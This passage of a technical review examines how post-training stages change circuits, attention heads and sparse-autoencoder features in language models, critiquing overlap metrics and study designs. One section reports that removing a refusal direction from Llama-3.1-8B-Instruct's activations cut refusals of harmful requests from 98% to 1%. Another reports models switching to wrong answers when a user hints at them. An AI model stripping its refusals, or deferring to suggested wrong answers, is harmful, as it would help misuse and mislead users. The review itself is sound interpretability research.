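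Overlap is still informative when it is very low or very high. When Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on each other's tasks, faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Circuits that share almost nothing don't do each other's tasks, and identical circuits do. Intermediate overlap predicts little, and most published edge overlaps between base and instruct models are intermediate. Hanna and colleagues also tried an asymmetric measure, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains, but it introduced new errors. They recommend measuring faithfulness directly and publishing each edge's score, so that comparisons can give more weight to important edges.

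### Circuits that combine two mechanisms

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit represents a single mechanism, as another experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows. The researchers mixed addition prompts and box prompts in equal numbers and extracted one circuit from the mixture. In Llama, the results were:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
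|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits are useless for each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit does both at least as well as they do. Of its edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its faithfulness couldn't tell that it contained two mechanisms. (The effect isn't universal. With plain attribution patching, two of Llama's six pairs of tasks didn't show it.)

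The same thing could happen within one task if a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. This would be a problem for comparisons of base and instruct models, because circuit discovery averages each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose that edge $a$ scores 1 when the model uses mechanism A and 0 when it uses mechanism B, and that edge $b$ does the reverse. If the base model uses A on 70% of prompts and the instruct model uses it on 30%, $a$'s average score falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and $b$'s rises from 0.3 to 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two circuits would share neither edge. This would look like rewiring, although both models contain the same two mechanisms and differ only in how often they use each one.

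One remedy is to compute edge scores for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores and extract a circuit from each cluster. When the researchers did this, the clusters separated different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, they mostly separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions, although the researchers had to specify the number of clusters. But only four of the seven pairs gave circuits that each worked clearly on a different variant, and random groups showed some of the same division in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

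The paper also cites work by Franco and colleagues, who found several circuits for the task about Mary and John and argued for describing circuits prompt by prompt. Applying this approach to base and instruct models would mean comparing the two versions' circuits on each prompt before averaging the overlaps. In the example above, this would show that the versions use the same circuit on many prompts.

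### Differences between prompts and between tasks

How much a circuit varies from prompt to prompt depends heavily on the size of its units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this variation in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that include addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of the model's components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

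With integrated gradients, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit. If a component had to appear on every prompt, the share fell to 38.5% on average. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons instead of whole components, the task's circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of a prompt's circuit. If base and instruct models received different prompts, a comparison of their neurons could therefore find very little overlap even if tuning had changed nothing.

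Whole components are consistent largely because many of them are important for every task. The circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average, and ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating the task's own, compared with 29.4 points less for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mainly attends to the beginning-of-text token.

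These results weaken the case that tuning preserves circuits when that case rests on an overlap of whole components. If the circuits for two unrelated tasks overlap by 0.56, a similar overlap between a base model and its instruct version may reflect components that the model needs for almost any task. This objection applies less to the head comparisons by Pandere and colleagues, because they exclude feed-forward blocks and use short lists of heads. But they would be more convincing with the same comparison for an unrelated task. If the top ten heads for that task overlapped much less, the high overlap between the versions would be evidence specifically about how they handle conflicts with known facts.

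### The effect of the method and the architecture

Changing the scoring method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from one layer to the next. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits overlap by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between circuits for two different tasks under integrated gradients.

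The method can even determine whether tuning seems to make a circuit more or less important. Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and, for comparison, a random set with the same number of each type of component. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The averages for Gemma 2 2B are:

| Scoring method | Units | Base | Instruct |
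|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Relevance patching | heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | neurons | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Relevance patching | neurons | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row alone would suggest that tuning made the circuits more important, and the third row alone would suggest the opposite. The changes under relevance patching are too small to support either conclusion.

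The design of the attention layers also affects how concentrated a circuit appears. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with only 8 heads each, which gives 26 × 9 = 234 components if each layer's feed-forward block counts as one. A circuit with 10% of them has about 23 components. Under integrated gradients, more than 93% of the components in the Gemma circuits are feed-forward blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. If two circuits each contained 23 of those 26 blocks, they would share at least 20, so their overlap would be at least 20/26 = 0.77 regardless of the tasks.

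Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and one feed-forward block. That makes 1,188 components, so the same 10% gives about 119. At most 36 of these can be feed-forward blocks, so at least 83 must be heads, and the circuits have much more room to differ. A base model and its instruct version share one architecture, so this doesn't favour either of them. But the same overlap can be strong evidence of preservation in one model family and weak evidence in another.

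### Features that seem to exist only after tuning

Since whole components are too general and neurons vary too much between prompts, researchers have looked for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. But Li and Subramani found that in Gemma 2 2B, circuits of features were about as specific to their tasks as circuits of neurons, and only slightly more consistent between prompts.

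Features can still help show whether tuning adds anything new. If a dictionary of features trained on the base model also reconstructs the chat model's activations, the chat model must still use most of the base model's features. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that dictionaries transferred well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but poorly for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually far during chat tuning.

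A good reconstruction could still miss a few new features. To find them, researchers train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models at once. Each feature has one activation $f$, which the two models share, and a separate direction for each model, $\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}$. If the base direction has a length of almost zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. The original training method minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on every feature,

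$$\mu f\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

which keeps the number of active features small.

This penalty can make a shared feature look like a new one in two ways. The first is by shrinking weak contributions to nothing. In a simplified case with one feature, suppose that a model's activation contains an amount $a$ of some concept and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $x$. Minimising $(a-x)^2 + \mu x$ gives

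$$x = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\mu}{2}\right).$$

With $\mu = 1$, a concept with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets reconstructed strengths of 1.5 and 0. The concept then seems exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents it at a fifth of the strength.

The second way is to split a concept in two. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature, or with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty, because $f\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert$ is the original expression multiplied out. Training therefore does not favor the single shared feature.

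Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025, using Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, that both problems occur in practice. They measured how much each supposedly chat-only feature helped explain the base model's activations, and found that many were present in the base model too. A different training rule, which limits the number of active features and doesn't penalise their size, greatly reduced the problem. Under this rule, a concept split into two features takes up two of the limited places, so training favours keeping it as one.

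A feature's absence from the base model's side of a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that tuning created it. Heads and edges that enter a circuit after tuning call for the same caution, because they may have been just below the cut-off in the base model. But not all the new features were artefacts. Those that passed the check in Gemma included several related to refusing requests and others that respond to false information or personal questions, which a model could plausibly learn in chat training.

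## Whether the kind of post-training changes the answer

The refusal features in Gemma may well be new, but comparing a base model with its chat version can't show which part of chat training produced them. A released instruct model has usually passed through several stages after pretraining, and each stage may have changed its circuits. Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1, has three stages, with a public checkpoint after each:

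1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example responses that people or other models wrote.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, takes two responses to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.
3. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own responses and makes those with high rewards more probable. In Tülu 3 the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct.

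Successive stages of post-training can have opposite effects. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how many directions the activations of Tülu 3.1 effectively use. The number rises during SFT and DPO but falls during RL. If a later stage partly reverses an earlier one, comparing the base and final models shows less change than took place.

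Even comparing neighbouring checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because developers usually change the data, learning rate and amount of training at the same time.

### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with SFT-only and instruct versions, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The results differ a good deal across the four properties it examines.

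To locate factual knowledge, they used pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the residual stream at one token and layer from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The resulting maps of important tokens and layers correlate at 0.98 or more between base and instruct models on every dataset.

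Some of this agreement follows from the design. The statements usually differ only in their subject, so patching any token before the subject has no effect in any model. The researchers also set the lower half of the values to zero before comparing the maps. The maps show only layers and tokens, so two models could match closely while using different heads.

Internal states patched from the base models into the tuned models almost always worked, but patches in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of knowledge still work after tuning, and that tuning also develops new ones.

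Truthfulness carries over most clearly from the base model to the instruct model. Du and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones to get a direction for truth. In Llama's instruct version, a classifier that uses the base model's direction scores within 4 percentage points of one that uses the instruct model's own. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction changes the instruct model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding or subtracting its own.

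Refusal carries over much less. The researchers found a direction for it in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They then removed it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to suppress refusals, or added it to cause them:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
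| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction hardly works here, which suggests that tuning built a different mechanism for refusal. But the base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly reflect what the requests are about. The direction can still cause refusals after tuning, since adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues also cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which an instruct model's refusal direction worked in the base model. If so, later parts of the base model can already turn such a direction into a refusal, and tuning may mainly have taught the model when to produce it.

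A classifier's failure to transfer to another checkpoint also doesn't show that the information has disappeared, because it may still be there in a form that the classifier can't read. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, trained classifiers to read from a model's activations which items in the prompt belong together. During post-training, the accuracy of a classifier fitted once changed differently from that of one refitted at each checkpoint.

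Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models. These last-layer neurons can make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. Base and tuned models have largely the same entropy neurons with similar output weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference. However, they didn't compare how strongly the neurons activate. Tuning could make the neurons more active without changing their output weights, so this result doesn't rule out gating.

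Meta and the Tülu project each started from the same Llama base model. Meta trained the instruct model, and Tülu trained the SFT model on its own data. Because the instruct model wasn't built from the SFT model, the difference between 36% and 1% in the table can't show what preference training or RL did to refusal.

### One circuit through successive stages

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used real successive checkpoints. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B" or a fake earlier answer from the model. In three of the five models they tested, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

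When the base model's query and output weights for the important heads were copied into the tuned model, it still followed cues about as often as before. The change in behaviour after tuning therefore doesn't come from those weights, but it could come from what the heads receive from the rest of the model.

The SFT stage seems to make the existing circuit work in a new format. Most of the base models already follow cues in plain text, but they rarely answer correctly in a chat template, which leaves few right answers for a cue to change. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as Tülu's SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads they had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the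 changed answers. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question had part of the same effect, even without training.

For the RL stage, Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. It rose from the DPO checkpoint to the RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests. To find the source, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the cued letter. Everything else used the checkpoint's own weights. If $s$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap accounts for is

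$$M = \frac{s_{\text{swapped}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{own}}}.$$

For suggested answers, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both Tülu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whichever checkpoint received the swap. Random sets of six other layers moved less than 0.3 of the difference. However, the researchers designed these controls after some random sets in an earlier round had moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference in Tülu. Those earlier sets included layer 17, which contains an important later head, so the change may also be able to act outside the middle layers.

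This is good evidence for gating at each stage, at least for this behaviour. The heads already matter in the base model, SFT brings them into use in chat, and RL strengthens the cue's effect, largely through attention in earlier layers. This also fits Zhou's finding that instruct models' upper layers depend on changes in lower layers.

The post-training recipe matters as well as the stage. Meta's instruct model has the same base model as Tülu-3-8B, but its susceptibility is 0.15 to 0.16 lower than that of Tülu's RL checkpoint. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu's RL stage didn't change susceptibility. This is weak evidence about RL in large models, though, because the stage changed the 70B model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's.

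### New heads in reasoning models

The strongest claims that post-training creates new circuits come from studies of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. *Thinking Sparks!* compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with versions of it that were trained further on mathematics. The original model was already instruction-tuned, so the results are about what reasoning training adds after instruction tuning.

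The researchers used attribution patching with averaged gradients to find a circuit in each version. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, then applied a further cut-off. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's. The original model's circuit has 56 heads. A version that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its larger R1 model has 32 emergent heads, and the researchers' own SFT version has 34.

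About half of the emergent heads in the SFT version appeared within 100 training steps, and most stayed until the end. The researchers saw a different pattern with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that samples several answers to each problem. If answer $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its training weight is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If the model gets 4 of 16 answers right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are all the same, so training favors no answer over another. GRPO can therefore reinforce a solution only if the model already solves the problem occasionally.

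Training with GRPO on the same mathematical data as the SFT version produced only 19 emergent heads. During training, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. The researchers interpret this as a search that tests heads and drops those that don't help.

A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT than for the main GRPO run. SFT could have moved many heads well past the cut-off, while GRPO left some near it, where they could easily cross back and forth. But learning rate can't explain everything, because in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO activated many heads late in training, much as SFT did, even though its learning rate was even lower. So the contrast between lasting heads under SFT and changing heads under RL may be partly specific to Qwen.

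The researchers tested whether the emergent heads matter by setting five to ten heads at a time to zero in the 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained. The scores are percentages of correct answers on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
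| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Heads only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The emergent heads seem to contribute something, but the differences are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. On GPQA and AMC, removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of the model's circuit lowered its scores more than removing the emergent ones did. In the 7B version, removing emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Whether a head is in one of these circuits is therefore a poor guide to how much removing it hurts performance.

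### New, or newly important?

All the heads exist before tuning, so a "new" head can only be one that has taken on a new function or become more important. The researchers also compared importance on a continuous scale. If $I$ is a head's share of the total edge scores, the change is

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}}.$$

A head with no importance before training gets $E = 1$. But $I$ counts only edges that pass the cut-off, so a head whose edges were all just below the cut-off also gets $E = 1$.

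Another problem is that the two models' circuits come from different inputs. For the original model, the clean prompt ended with the start of its own solution ("To determine the..."), and the corrupted prompt ended with the start of a reasoning model's solution ("Okay, so I have this problem..."). For the reasoning model, the researchers swapped the two. The circuits may therefore include heads that respond to the style of the opening rather than to the mathematics.

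In Qwen3-8B, the input alone can change the circuit substantially, because the model's template can switch explicit reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the circuit had no attention heads unique to that mode, but switching reasoning off added many. The researchers suggest that these extra heads compensate for the missing reasoning, although the model solved 30% of the AIME 2024 problems with reasoning off, compared with 80% with it on. Zeroing some of the extra heads raised the score from 30% to 36.6%, but when the model was allowed up to 64 attempts per problem, it did slightly better with them intact.

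The extra heads appeared without any training, so a difference between the circuits of two models that received different prompts is weak evidence that training created new heads.

Another ablation gives the most direct evidence on whether the SFT heads are new. Zeroing about five of them lowered the score on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, from 56.0 to almost zero. The scores without ablation match the original model's, so the researchers seem to have run this test on the model before SFT. If they did, the heads were already essential, which contradicts the paper's claim that emergent heads are negligible before training.

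The researchers contrast their findings with Prakash and colleagues' work on entity tracking, and suggest that the kind of task and training determines how much a circuit reorganises. That may well be true, but these experiments fit a milder version of the claim, that existing heads become more important for writing long solutions. A much better test would be to run both models on the same prompts and solution text, then ablate the same heads in each.

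### Circuit damage under supervised and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at others, and earlier work found that RL causes less of this forgetting than SFT. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (ICML, 2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues asked whether RL also does less damage to circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, so this study also starts with an instruct model.

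To find the circuits, they used pairs of chemistry prompts with different answers and learned a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for every head. The mask mixes the head's output on the original prompt, $a_h$, with its output on the other prompt, $a'_h$:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h + m_h\,a'_h.$$

Training the masks makes the other prompt's answer more probable, with a penalty on the sum of the mask values that keeps the circuit small. Rojas Nunez and colleagues call a head vulnerable if its mask value after SFT is lower than its value after RL by more than a set margin $\delta$:

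$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta.$$

This definition only counts heads that do worse under SFT. A head that RL weakened more would not appear, so the overlap with the original circuit is a fairer comparison. That circuit has 297 of the model's 576 heads, which means that even random circuits would share many heads with it. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures:

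| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the original circuit's heads retained | 52% | 68% |
| Share a random circuit of the same size would retain | 46% | 51% |
| Jaccard overlap with the original circuit | 0.38 | 0.52 |

After allowing for chance, RL still preserves more of the original circuit than SFT does, with overlap 17 points above the random level compared with 6 for SFT. But the SFT figure is suspiciously low, because it would mean that training on science questions left a circuit with hardly more in common with the original than a random one. Unstable masks, like the gates that Nam and colleagues trained, could produce the same result. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how much two sets of masks for the same model overlap, so it's hard to tell how much of the change is real.

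It's also unclear what the comparison measures. According to the paper's description of its method, the RL model continues from the SFT model, so RL would have restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. But the paper's plot of circuit retention during training starts both runs at 100%, as if each had begun from the original model. Retention under SFT falls to 59.0% by the second epoch, while under RL it falls to 69.8% and then recovers to 72.5%. If the RL model did continue from the SFT model, the study shows the effect of adding RL after SFT, not of replacing SFT with RL.

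The link to forgetting is indirect too. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model kept more of its earlier abilities, but they looked for circuits only on the new science task and didn't check whether the circuits for those earlier abilities had survived. In this experiment, the RL model forgot less even though its outputs moved further from the original model's, which challenges the usual explanation that RL forgets less because its outputs stay closer.

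*Thinking Sparks!* also reports that SFT changes the set of heads more than RL does, but SFT's effect on circuit size differs between the two studies. It adds many heads in the mathematical models and shrinks the circuit in the science model. Together, the studies give some support to the idea that RL changes circuits less than SFT does, but they don't support a general rule about how SFT affects circuit size.

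### Retrieval heads under continued pretraining

Further training that doesn't teach a model to follow requests can also change its attention heads. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They then continued pretraining on texts of up to 262,144 tokens, and counted retrieval heads using the copy-based detector with its usual threshold of 0.1. They averaged each count over three training runs.

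| Width of each head | Retrieval heads before | Retrieval heads after | Present both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

In the models with the narrowest heads, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7, and all the earlier ones remained. The other models changed less. About a tenth of the training data resembled instruction-tuning data, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of longer texts from that of instruction tuning. Still, an increase in retrieval heads after instruction tuning would not show that learning to follow instructions caused it, since training on longer texts can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B point to the same conclusion.

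The added heads may not be new either, since they could have been just below the threshold before. The measurements also differed slightly, because the researchers rescaled attention for long texts in the models from before continued pretraining, but not in those from after it.

Tokui and colleagues also repeated the training with the weight matrices in all the attention layers frozen. In the models with the widest heads, scores on a set of long-text tasks still rose by 7.35 points out of 100, and training those matrices added only another 2.32. In the models with the narrowest heads, freezing the matrices removed the whole improvement. A model can therefore get better at retrieval while its heads keep the same weights, because the rest of the network changes what those heads receive and how it uses their output.
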